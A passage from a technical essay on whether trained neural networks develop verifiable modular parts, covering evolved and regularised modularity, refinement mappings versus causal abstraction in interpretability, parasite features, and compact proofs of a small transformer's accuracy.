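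If this is right, interfaces are the best place for an analyst to start, and the J-space looks somewhat like a format of this kind, with many components reading the same word-like directions. But the argument assumes two specialised parts that exchange messages, so it can't show that a network has such parts. Working software doesn't always have clearly separate parts. The database MySQL contains a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and runs in the inner loop of almost every query. Two decades of optimisation have not divided it into separate pieces. The function as a whole has a boundary, since it has a name, arguments and callers, but the code inside is still tangled.

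The addition experiment also fits badly with the claim that a third part adopts an existing format, because the network learned a second adder instead of sending c and d to the first. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it is hard for networks to learn to represent data the same way along different routes.

Even where a stable format exists, training enforces it only as far as needed to reduce errors on the training data. An unusual input might produce an activation that one component reads as "cup" and another reads as nothing in particular. A format is also less than a specification, because someone verifying the planner could know that a certain direction stands for "cup" without knowing that the recogniser will use it whenever there is a cup, and only then.

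### What a proof could take from this

Premise 4 is that nothing recovered from a trained network substitutes for a written interface and specification. The masks and the recurrent networks are good evidence that some functions are separable, mostly in small networks and for functions the experimenters had named in advance. They don't show encapsulation, because the results are only averages over the inputs tested, and in most of these experiments the unintended effects weren't zero even on average.

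The addition network comes closest to having a specified part. The weights for a + b have an exact specification, (a + b) modulo 100, and only 10,000 possible inputs, so one could prove the isolated subnetwork correct by running it on all of them. But the specification came from the people who set the task, and the LSTM that receives both sums at once has only 100 million possible inputs, so it can be verified without dividing it into parts. The language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a proof would benefit from having parts. But the role given to a subcomponent, such as detecting "it is", comes from studying what the weights do. Like a formula from Daikon, it describes observed behaviour and is not yet a specification of what the rest of the network may rely on.

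## When evolution and training produce modular structure

The network that learned to add developed two separate adders without anyone designing them, while other trained networks show hardly any separation. Biologists have a similar puzzle, since brains, metabolic pathways and gene networks contain fairly independent parts that nobody designed. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* sorts the proposed explanations into two classes. Modular structure may give an organism an advantage, such as robustness or quicker adaptation, or it may be a side effect of something else, such as gene duplication.

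### Goals that share subgoals

Most of the evidence comes from simulated evolution. A program starts with a population of random networks, scores each one on a task and copies the better ones more often, with random changes to their connections. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon compared fixed goals with "modularly varying goals", which keep changing but always combine the same subgoals. Fixed goals produced networks without clear modules, while modularly varying goals produced networks with a module for each subgoal.

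One task of this kind uses an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side count as objects. One goal is to answer "true" if both sides contain an object, and the other is to answer "true" if either side does. Suppose a network already has a node that outputs 1 if there is an object on the left and −1 if there isn't, and another node that does the same for the right. A final node can combine their outputs L and R by checking whether

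L + R + b ≥ 0

With b = −1 this is true only if both sides contain an object, and with b = 0 it is true if either does. So a network with these two modules can switch goals by changing one number, but a network that mixes all eight pixels from the start may need many changes at once. Kashtan and Alon suggest that alternating goals move the population to a region where good networks for each goal lie close together. Such goals can also make evolution much faster. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) studies this effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

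The modules don't last if the goal stops changing. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, 2007) say that even a network that starts out modular quickly acquires connections that reduce its modularity, because those connections increase its fitness. They also found that, in nature, bacteria from more variable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks. That is only a correlation, and these bacteria may differ in other ways.

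Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, proposed an explanation for modularity that doesn't need goals to change over time. One set of genes must produce different patterns of activity in different parts of an animal, and modules let evolution add a new pattern without disturbing the old ones. In the simulations that *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* describes, selection for a second pattern raised a normalised modularity score from about −0.2 to 2.5 on average. The increase was larger in networks with fewer connections.

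Changing goals don't always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations of hosts and parasites in which the target kept alternating but modularity never increased, whatever the settings. The main model changed the entire target each time, so there may have been no shared subgoal to preserve. But modules also didn't appear in a version where only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest.

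### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, questioned whether natural environments change in the required way, and often enough. They tested the simpler idea that modules appear because connections use material and energy. Natural selection should therefore favour brains with fewer and shorter connections.

They used the retina task with a fixed goal, an object on both sides. Each run had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations, and they did 50 runs for each condition. In one condition, selection depended only on accuracy. In the other, it also favoured networks whose connections had a low total squared length, although this cost counted only a quarter of the time. Their measure of modularity, Q, is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance. (For comparison, the best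 grouping of the six-file invoice program has a Q of about 0.36.)

| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Networks whose two modules separate the left and right inputs | 0% | 56% |
| Networks with a pair of nodes that solve the two halves perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations for a perfect network to adapt to the "either side" goal | 65 | 3 |

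Penalizing connections made the networks more accurate as well as more modular, possibly because a network with fewer connections has fewer numbers to tune. Clune and colleagues also found perfectly accurate networks at many levels of modularity, so selection for accuracy alone did not tend to favour modular ones. Among the perfectly accurate networks with the lowest penalties, a lower penalty was associated with higher modularity.

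Basing the connection cost on the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not have the same effect, so selection against connections matters, not just the supply of sparse networks. With a fixed goal, the connection cost produced about as much modularity as modularly varying goals did at their most effective switching rate, and more than they did when they switched slowly.

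A network can have a high Q without its modules corresponding to parts of the task. The cost also raised Q on a task that needed information from all eight pixels together, though by less. Even on the retina task, 44% of the networks that evolved with the cost didn't separate left from right.

After reading a preprint of the paper, another group found that a connection cost also made computer chip designs modular. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (Dehghani, 2026) reports a different pattern in networks evolved to predict a chaotic system. The networks' connection cost fell as they evolved, but their modularity stayed within a narrow range. The evolutionary search could adjust only five general settings, such as the size of the network and the number of connections per node, so it couldn't choose which individual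 connections to keep.

The evidence that a connection cost produces modularity is weaker for networks that learn. Clune and colleagues mention a 1992 study in which a preference for short connections made trained networks more modular, and a 2001 study that failed to reproduce this with other learning algorithms. The rule for changing the weights seems to matter in evolution too. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that multiply a connection's strength by a random number with mutations that add a random number to it. Multiplication leaves a zero at zero and a weak connection weak, and it produced modular networks when the goals were modular, but addition did not. Gradient descent also adds to the weights, although the amounts aren't random.

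### Noise and the rotation argument

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) used gradient descent to train a network on a task with four independent parts. The network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each output had to be a different nonlinear function of its corresponding input (y₁ = f₁(x₁), y₂ = f₂(x₂) and so on). Ordinary training produced a network that mixed the inputs and then separated them again, rather than the obvious design of four separate channels.

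Qian and colleagues then added random noise to the activations during training. For a neuron with activation h, the noise had variance σ²|h|^α. With α = 0 the noise is additive, and its size doesn't depend on the activation. With α = 1 it resembles the Poisson noise of real neurons, and with α = 2 it is multiplicative, so a neuron twice as active has noise twice as large.

Additive noise left the network mixed. To see why, suppose the last layer computes y = W(h + η) + b, where η is the noise. The noise changes the output by Wη, and because it is independent from neuron to neuron, the expected squared error is

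σ² × (sum over all i and j of Wᵢⱼ² |hⱼ|^α)

For α = 0, this is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Additive noise therefore has the same effect as weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights. Now mix the hidden neurons with a rotation R, so that h becomes Rh, and replace W with WRᵀ to undo the mixing. The output is unchanged, since RᵀR is the identity matrix. The sum of the squared weights is unchanged too, because a rotation doesn't alter the length of any row of W. Mixing costs nothing, so the penalty gives training no reason to avoid it. (This assumes a linear network. A ReLU network can't always rotate its neurons freely, but the penalty itself is just as indifferent to mixing.)

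For example, suppose two hidden neurons hold p and q, and the outputs copy them. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the neurons hold (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. Here are the expected squared errors, in multiples of σ², when p = 1 and q = 0:

| Noise | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (α = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson (α = 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Multiplicative (α = 2) | 1 | 1 |

With Poisson noise, whether mixing increases the error here depends on the data. Spreading one signal over two neurons increases their total activation, and therefore the error. But if p and q are both 1, the error is 2 for the separate neurons and 1.41 for the mixed ones. Qian and colleagues got modules in a linear network with Poisson noise, using training examples in which only one input was active at a time.

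Multiplicative noise favours neither arrangement in the table, and it failed to produce modules in a linear network. But in the original nonlinear network, both Poisson and multiplicative noise produced four clear channels. The general nonlinear case is too hard to calculate exactly, so this result rests mainly on experiments. Part of the explanation may be that a mixed network relies on unwanted signals cancelling out. If two neurons with activations of 5 are meant to cancel and each has 10% noise, the typical error is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7, whereas a silent neuron has no multiplicative noise.

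Qian and colleagues also produced four channels when they replaced the noise with a deterministic penalty, the weighted-activity regulariser. It multiplies each squared weight by the squared activation of the neuron it comes from, then adds up the results. Penalising the activations alone worked too, but left some neurons permanently inactive. The weighted-activity regulariser was less effective with tanh and sigmoid neurons, which level off when their input is large.

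Dropout had a similar effect because it is a form of multiplicative noise. It sets an activation h to zero with some small probability p, which is the same as adding −h with probability p, so the average squared noise is ph².

When the task required two of the inputs to mix, the regularised network mixed them in a single layer and kept the channels separate everywhere else. That was the first layer if the functions needed mixed inputs, and the last layer if the task mixed the functions' outputs.

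The number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent factors. To learn that y₁ doesn't depend on x₂, a network that could learn any function has to compare examples that lie close together. With D inputs, it needs at least D examples inside a small box. If the box covers a tenth of each input's range, it occupies 10^−D of the space, so the total is roughly a constant times D × 10^D examples. Leaving out the constant, that is 40,000 for four inputs and 100 billion for ten. A learner given the correct grouping of inputs in advance could treat the task as D small problems and would need far fewer examples.

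### Sparse networks and their parts

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied a connection cost to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Their networks controlled an agent that had to either reach a goal while avoiding obstacles or go to the correct key of two, on a small grid. Each neuron had a position, and training penalized longer connections more. It also regularly swapped neurons within a layer to bring strongly connected ones closer together.

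Modules appeared for separate axes of movement, such as left–right and up–down. Disabling one module in a strongly penalised network reduced movement along its axis by 83% in one example and 95% in another. Unlike in the evolved retina networks, the penalty hurt performance. By the time modules emerged, the success rate had dropped by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks, but only by 0.8% in the key task.

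With a strong enough penalty, the modules in the obstacle tasks became fully independent. A missing connection transmits nothing on any input, so it is better evidence of encapsulation than a small average effect. But the agent takes only one action at a time, so the modules still compete at the output, and whether the agent moves left can depend on the score for moving up. In the key task, both modules needed the identity of the target key and continued to use it.

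*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) left out distance and penalised the absolute sizes of the weights. Unlike a squared penalty, this penalty depends on rotation. In the example with p and q, the absolute weights add up to 2 for separate neurons and 2.83 for mixed ones. The absolute penalty also pushes weak connections all the way to zero, because reducing a weight from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty by 0.1, compared with 0.01 under a squared penalty.

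Shi and colleagues trained their main network to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at the same time from two seven-bit numbers, a and b. They then silenced weights one at a time to see which mattered for each task. Keeping only the important weights for one task preserved much of the accuracy on that task and reduced it on the others. The last hidden layer scored 0.88 with a fairly strong penalty and 0.28 without one on a scale of how strongly the important weights specialise in single tasks. The first layer stayed mostly shared across tasks. A squared penalty produced larger and less specialised parts. A very small transformer trained on the same tasks also had task-specific parts.

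Shi and colleagues also tested whether the parts would work in a new arrangement. They fed a and the output of the part for a + b into the part for multiplication, and obtained a(a + b) without retraining. With the stronger penalties, the new arrangement was at least as accurate on average as the original network. These parts have something close to an interface and a specification, but the experimenters supplied both by giving each task its own output in a known binary format and turning the intermediate results back into clean bits before passing them on. People can therefore reuse the parts, but the test doesn't show that the trained network does so itself.

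The two results on absolute-weight penalties seem to conflict. In the task with four independent functions, Qian and colleagues found that such a penalty made connections sparse without producing clear modules. The tasks and measures differ, so it is hard to tell whether the results really do conflict.

### Large language models

How far does the training of a large language model meet these conditions?

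- Changing goals with shared subgoals: partly. Text involves many tasks that share skills such as grammar and arithmetic, but a training step averages over a mixture of them instead of switching from one to another. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's explanation may fit better, since one set of weights has to respond differently in different contexts.
- A cost on connections: usually not. The hardware multiplies whole matrices, so leaving one connection unused saves no time. Developers often use weight decay, but that is the penalty that rotation leaves unchanged.
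- Noise that grows with activation: only weakly. Dropout would provide it, but some developers omit it, as in the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied. Rounding errors also grow with the size of a number, but in a common 16-bit format they are at most about 0.4% of it, compared with typical noise of 10% in the multiplicative experiments.
- Neurons that don't level off: mostly yes, at least for large positive inputs to the MLPs.
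- Enough data: probably not, if the estimate of D × 10^D applies. Ten trillion examples would then be enough for only about 11 independent factors. But language may be easier than this worst case, because many factors don't vary independently and a single sentence may involve only a few of them.

So these experiments give little reason to expect ordinary training to produce strongly separated modules in a language model, though language models may have other pressures towards modularity that nobody has tested in small networks.

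### Modules for the system and modules for people

In the retina experiments, the modular networks themselves benefited by adapting to a new goal in a few generations. The regularised networks in the noise experiments also coped better with noise once they had enough training data to become modular.

In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary recurrent networks with networks that had separate halves for two tasks learned in sequence. The division mattered only when training began with small weights rather than large ones.

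Soligo and colleagues instead wanted modules that would help people understand the agent's decisions, and they accepted a lower success rate in return. They suggest that people could also verify relatively independent modules in isolation. A recognisable role such as "moves left and right" is enough for a reader, but verification would also need a statement of when the agent should move left. Modules can also be useful to a system even if nobody can describe what they do.

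Another experiment by Qian and colleagues shows that a module can be cleanly separated and still compute the wrong function. They built a network with a separate channel for each of two inputs and trained it to compute a function of x₁² + x₂², using only pairs of inputs with the same sign. Most networks learned the square in each channel and also gave correct answers for opposite signs. But in two or three runs out of 20, each channel learned a function that was positive for positive inputs and negative for negative ones. This fitted the training examples, but when the inputs had opposite signs, the two channels partly cancelled and the answer was wrong. Requiring each channel to give the same output for x and −x would have ruled this out, but separating the channels didn't impose that requirement.

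## Refinement mappings compared with causal abstraction

When researchers say that a channel in a network computes the square of its input, they match a number inside the network with a variable in an algorithm that somebody wrote down. Software engineers have long used refinement mappings to match programs with specifications in a similar way. Interpretability researchers use a relation called causal abstraction, which looks much the same. If it did the same job, premise 4 would be in doubt.

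### Refinement mappings

The specification of a clock that displays only the hour has one variable, h, which starts at 12, and one kind of step, which moves h to the next hour. A second clock displays hours and minutes, so its state is a pair (h, m), which starts at (12, 0). Does the second clock implement the hour clock?

A refinement mapping is a function f from the implementation's states to the specification's states. It must send every initial state to an initial state, and every step of the implementation to an allowed step of the specification or to no step at all. It must also leave the visible part of the specification's state as it is. Here f(h, m) = h will do:

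- The initial state (12, 0) becomes 12, where the hour clock starts.
- If m is below 59, the step from (h, m) to (h, m + 1) becomes h to h, so the hour clock does nothing.
- If m is 59, the minutes return to 0 and h moves on to the next hour, as the hour clock allows.

These checks cover every run of the clock, however long. Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, use the same pair of clocks to explain why a specification must permit "stuttering" steps, in which nothing it describes changes. There are 59 of them between one change of hour and the next. (The checks show only that the clock never displays a wrong hour, so a clock that stopped at 3:17 would pass. If the specification also requires the clock to keep going, the mapping has to preserve that too.)

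Most specifications also have hidden variables. In another of Lamport and Merz's examples, a program reads integers and outputs the average so far after each one. The specification keeps a count and a sum, while the implementation keeps the whole list. After the inputs 3 and −2, the specification has a count of 2 and a sum of 1, and the implementation has ⟨3, −2⟩. The mapping computes the count from the list's length and the sum by adding its entries. But the implementation extends its list when a number arrives, and the specification updates its variables only when the average is output, so between those steps the mapping has to leave out the last entry.

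Lamport and Merz credit the underlying idea to Tony Hoare, whose abstraction functions (1972) map the data stored by a single module to the abstract value it represents. Suppose a module keeps a queue in an array containing 7, 4, 9, 2, 0, and records that the queue starts at the 4 and has two entries. The abstraction function gives the queue ⟨4, 9⟩ and ignores the other numbers. Adding 5 to the queue overwrites the 2, and the function then gives ⟨4, 9, 5⟩. Once somebody has proved that every operation changes the queue as specified, programmers who use the module can reason about the queue without considering the array.

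### History and prophecy variables

A correct implementation may have no refinement mapping. If we swap the roles in the averaging example, the specification keeps the list and the implementation keeps only the count and the sum. The outputs are still right, but no function can recover the list, because ⟨3, −2⟩ and ⟨0, 1⟩ both have a count of 2 and a sum of 1. Adding a history variable, which records past inputs, fixes this. Nothing in the program reads it, so the program's visible behaviour stays the same, but the mapping can use it.

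*The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) describes two more obstacles. One is that a specification may make choices earlier than it needs to. Suppose a system displays ten arbitrary values, and the specification chooses all ten before displaying any, while the implementation chooses each one as it goes. A prophecy variable holds a prediction of the implementation's choices, which the implementation must then follow. The prediction can be any ten values, so the implementation can still display any ten.

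A specification may also take more steps than the implementation. If the specification counts hidden seconds one at a time and the implementation counts them in tens, the implementation changes the minute after six steps instead of sixty. Adding an extra variable to the implementation gives it more steps, in which only that variable changes.

Abadi and Lamport proved that these additions are enough. Suppose S₁ implements S₂, meaning that every visible behaviour of S₁ is also a visible behaviour of S₂. Then one can add history and prophecy variables to S₁, without changing its visible behaviour, so that a refinement mapping to S₂ exists. (Their prophecy variables can also add the missing steps.) The theorem has three conditions:

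- S₁ is machine closed. Its rules for single steps already exclude everything that must never happen, so its requirements about what must eventually happen don't add further prohibitions.
- S₂ has finite invisible nondeterminism. Any finite stretch of visible behaviour leaves only finitely many possibilities for the hidden state.
- S₂ is internally continuous. If a complete run violates S₂, its visible part and some finite portion of the whole run are enough to show this.

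A refinement mapping can be hard to find even when one exists. Lamport and Merz admit that they never managed to define the original prophecy variables for a realistic example. Their replacement variables predict which of several actions will happen next, and they find these much easier to use.

### Causal abstraction

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and always gets the right answer. A researcher suspects that it first computes s = a + b and then s + c. The researcher can't confirm this from the outputs alone, because computing b + c first and then adding a would give the same outputs.

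An interchange intervention tests the idea by mixing two runs. The researcher runs the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), and records the activations that supposedly represent s. Then they run it on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), replace those activations with the recorded ones and let the network finish. In the algorithm, the same swap gives s = 9 and c = 3, so the network should output 12. If the activations represented only a, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

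The variable may be spread across several neurons. Suppose the hidden layer has two neurons, h₁ = a + b + c and h₂ = a + b − c, and the output is h₁. The base input gives (6, 0) and the source input gives (15, 3). Copying h₁ from the source into the base run makes the output 15, and copying h₂ leaves it at 6, so both neurons fail the test. But half the sum of the neurons is s, and half their difference is c. Setting s to its source value of 9 and keeping c at its base value of 3 changes the neurons to (12, 6), so the output is 12, as the test requires.

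The function that turns (h₁, h₂) into (s, c) is an alignment map. An alignment map is an invertible function on a layer's activations, and the researcher divides its outputs into one group for each of the algorithm's variables and one group for the rest. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two respond in matching ways to all matching interventions. Researchers usually train the map by gradient descent, a method called distributed alignment search. They then measure the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

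More than one algorithm can get a perfect score on the same network. If a hidden layer only copies a, b and c, and the next layer adds all three at once, the test succeeds whether the intermediate variable is a + b, b + c or a + c.

### Point by point

| | Refinement mapping | Causal abstraction, as researchers usually test it |
|---|---|---|
| Upper level | The engineers' specification, usually written before the program | A researcher's hypothesis, written after training |
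| Coverage | Every behaviour | A sample of base and source inputs |
| What has to match | Each step from a state the program can reach | The output after a swap of internal values |
| Standard | Exact | A percentage |
| Chaining | Mappings compose | Scores get weaker with each level |

Causal abstraction is defined exactly, but in practice researchers test a sample of swaps and report the percentage that match. This matters most when mappings are chained. If f maps a program to a design and g maps the design to the requirements, then g(f(x)) maps the program to the requirements, so engineers can connect requirements to machine code through many small proofs. If each of ten levels instead matches the next on 95% of the corresponding swaps, the top and bottom might agree on only half of them.

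Causal abstraction is more demanding in one way, because a refinement mapping implies nothing about what would happen if someone intervened to change one of the program's variables. The mapping may even depend on a history variable that the program never reads. In causal abstraction, interventions are supposed to show whether the network uses a variable.

### What the map is for

One diagnosis is that the two relations differ mainly in what they use the mapping for. The claim that a clock implements the hour clock is about which hours it displays, and the definition of implementation doesn't mention a mapping. The mapping is only a way to prove the claim. If it passes the checks, the clock displays the right hours, however contorted the mapping is. By contrast, the claim that a network computes a + b on the way to its answer is true or false only relative to some way of reading the activations.

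Refinement also depends on how we interpret the implementation's states. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a specification in which a register starts at −3 and an implementation in which it starts with the bits 1111100. Those bits mean −3 in one common encoding of negative numbers and −4 in another, so we can't say whether the implementation is correct until we specify the encoding. If we can interpret states however we like, even a clock that runs backwards implements the hour clock, because we can read 11 as 1, 10 as 2 and so on.

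Engineers avoid this problem by deciding in advance how to read the visible state and making no claims about the rest. Researchers using causal abstraction also decide in advance how to read the network's inputs and outputs, but they make claims about the internal states in between, which have no fixed reading. A complicated map is a problem there because the researcher chooses it while testing the claim that depends on it.

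### Any algorithm for any network

How much harm becomes clear if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Take the network that copies a, b and c and adds them all at once. Now consider a silly algorithm that first computes u = a³ and then returns

u + (a + b − a³) + c

Its answers are always right because the cubes cancel. If u comes from the source input (4, 5, 6) and everything else from the base input (1, 2, 3), it returns 64 + 2 + 3 = 69.

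The alignment map that turns (a, b, c) into (a³, a + b − a³, c) is invertible. After the swap, the values are (64, 2, 3). Undoing the map gives a = 4, b = 62 and c = 3, which the network adds to get 69. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the silly algorithm passes perfectly even though all the cubing happens in the map and none in the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is no accident. With unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network, under five conditions:

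- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network's layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations then contain the whole input, so the map can calculate any of the algorithm's variables. A swap may produce a combination that no real input produces, but the map can send that combination to activations that give the required output.

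The researchers also trained such maps, using invertible neural networks. One task was to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's only intermediate variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. The maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, at every size tested from 31 million to 410 million parameters. A random network can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this result, and the map itself must have learned to do the task.

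The largest of these models began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. A linear map came close to that score only for the fully trained model. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that formally, and linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

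The choice of map also changed what a small network seemed to do. The network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched within both pairs or within neither. With linear maps, the results of the two comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, but with non-linear maps they were equally easy to find in every layer. Researchers therefore face a dilemma, because linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can find variables that aren't there.

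### Parasite features

Linear maps are not safe either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "the man is" and "the woman is". Suppose one direction in the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model writes.

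Let g be the value of this neuron, −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and let n be the amount of the verb direction, −1 for both because both subjects are singular. A positive n would produce "are". Now choose an alignment map with the coordinates p = g + n and q = g − n:

| | g | n | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "man" | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| Source: "woman" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| "man" with p from "woman" | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

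The swap changes n from −1 to 2, so the model writes "the man are". The subject's gender seems to control the number of the verb, although the gender neuron does nothing.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It links a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They proved that an invertible linear map can always make this link if the inputs are separated widely enough along the first direction, relative to the shift needed along the second. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

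The history variable in the averaging program is as inert as the gender neuron, but it helps to prove a true claim about outputs, and nobody concludes that the program uses it. The gender neuron case fits the diagnosis well because the inert neuron supports a false claim about how the model works.

In one experiment, a rotation followed by a linear map on only two dimensions made gender appear to control verb number in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. That relationship is implausible, but a second experiment tested a plausible feature, the carry in two-digit addition. Adding 27 and 64 involves carrying a one, while adding 18 and 11 does not, so copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible maps found one that controlled the answers.

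The map probably found a representation of the carry that the model doesn't use when it adds. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. When the researchers removed both directions, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They acknowledge that this isn't conclusive, because other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one. The model may also represent the carry in a non-linear way that the map didn't find.

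As a check, they applied the same kind of map to a real feature, verb agreement with singular or plural subjects. This time, the direction that separated the inputs was not perpendicular to the one that steered the output. Plotting the two directions could therefore help expose parasites, though perpendicular directions are only one sign that two features are unrelated.

### Replies

Researchers had already disagreed about interventions that use parts of a network that normally don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues called the results illusions, and Wu and colleagues replied that using such parts isn't always a mistake. Sutter and colleagues agree that an inactive direction alone doesn't prove a feature false, but they object to linking two directions that the model never links. They still favour more flexible maps where simple ones fail, as long as researchers check for parasites.

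Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept much of the triviality theorem's conclusion. They say a network does, in a minimal sense, implement every algorithm that some map can match to it, because anyone who has the map can control the outputs just as the algorithm predicts. But such a claim may be true and still explain very little. They think a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new situations, and most maps won't do this.

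There is some evidence for this reply. The non-linear map failed when it was tested on sentences about giving that contained names absent from the training sentences. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira. Their emphasis on how hard it was to learn the maps that the theorem guarantees is less convincing. Accuracy stayed near 50% for one algorithm, but the non-linear maps for several others were nearly perfect.

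Generalisation can't be the whole answer, though, because the cubing map works for all numbers. Its flaw is that it is needlessly complicated. Geiger and colleagues mention a preference for compact algorithms but don't make it a rule.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to supply one. They explain each part of a network in two ways, by its place in the structure and by what it computes, and require the two explanations to agree. Among the explanations that reproduce each part's function to within a chosen error, they prefer the one with the shortest total description. That total includes the description needed to relate the parts to human concepts, so a contorted map makes it longer. By any sensible measure, "add three numbers" is shorter than a description of cubing one of them and later undoing the cubing.

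Their proposal also has a counterpart to chaining, called refinement, which rewrites a network as simpler parts that together compute the same function. These rewritings compose, but small errors in explaining the parts can add up to a large one. If ten parts run in sequence, each explanation is wrong by at most ε, and each part can magnify errors in its input tenfold, the final error could be about 1.1 billion times ε.

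The proposal is also largely theoretical. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression makes explanations simpler for people, provided that networks that are easier to interpret always get shorter descriptions. Somebody would have to design a measure of description length that meets this condition, and nobody knows whether one exists for large networks.

Another response is to do without an upper level. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat a match with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient, and test whether two networks share an algorithm without naming it. They alter parts of each network that don't matter for the task, then check whether the altered versions' activations are closer to those of their own original than to those of the other network. On a task like the one about the mango, comparing Pythia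 with GPT-2 models gave a score of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, while comparisons within the two families gave 0.73 and 0.92. This method might let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. But it doesn't provide anything to prove, and the comparison of activations is itself linear.

Someone who only wants a proof about a network's outputs could ignore much of this dispute. As in refinement, a strange map would be an acceptable witness if it were exact on every permitted input and the upper level were a specification people wanted. The triviality theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, but it doesn't help produce one, because it assumes that the network already solves the task. High interchange intervention accuracy on a sample doesn't establish that assumption.

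## Proofs about networks that use structure found inside them

Knowing how a network works might make it easier to prove that the network solves its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 small transformers. Each reads a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The transformers have one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights each. On average, they output the correct number for 99.92% of lists.

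That figure is exact because a computer can try all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. Doing so is already a proof, but every extra number in the list makes the proof 64 times as long. Gross and colleagues wanted much shorter proofs, even if these guaranteed a lower accuracy.

### From an explanation to a proof

They first worked out how the networks find the largest number. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number smaller by one, so most of its attention usually goes to the largest. It then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the list hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, through which the last number affects the output without passing through the head.

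Here is a simplified version of how this shortens a proof, with invented numbers. Suppose a computer has checked three facts against the weights, and the order of the list has no effect at all:

- Attention: whatever the last number is, each number gets at least 4 times as much attention as the number one below it would.
- Copying: full attention to a number puts that number's score at least 20 above every other score, and never puts any score more than 25 above another.
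- Direct path: it changes the difference between two scores by at most 5.

Each fact is about a 64 × 64 table, so the computer has to check about 12,000 entries instead of 16.8 million lists.

Now take the list 17, 50, 3, 48. The number 50 gets at least 16 times as much attention as any of the others, and therefore at least 16/19 of the total. Its score is ahead of every other score by at least

(16/19) × 20 − (3/19) × 25 − 5 ≈ 7.9

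The same calculation works for every list in which no number is exactly one less than the largest. There are 63⁴ + 1 of these, or 93.9% of all lists, so the network's accuracy is at least 93.9%. For 50, 49, 49, 49 the calculation gives −4.3, which is inconclusive, so the proof counts that list as a mistake even if the network gets it right.

A slightly longer proof also counts how many numbers are one less than the largest. If there is only one such number, the right answer is still ahead by at least 2.7. The only lists still not covered have one copy of the largest number and two or three copies of the number one below it. These are rare, so the guarantee rises to 99.86%.

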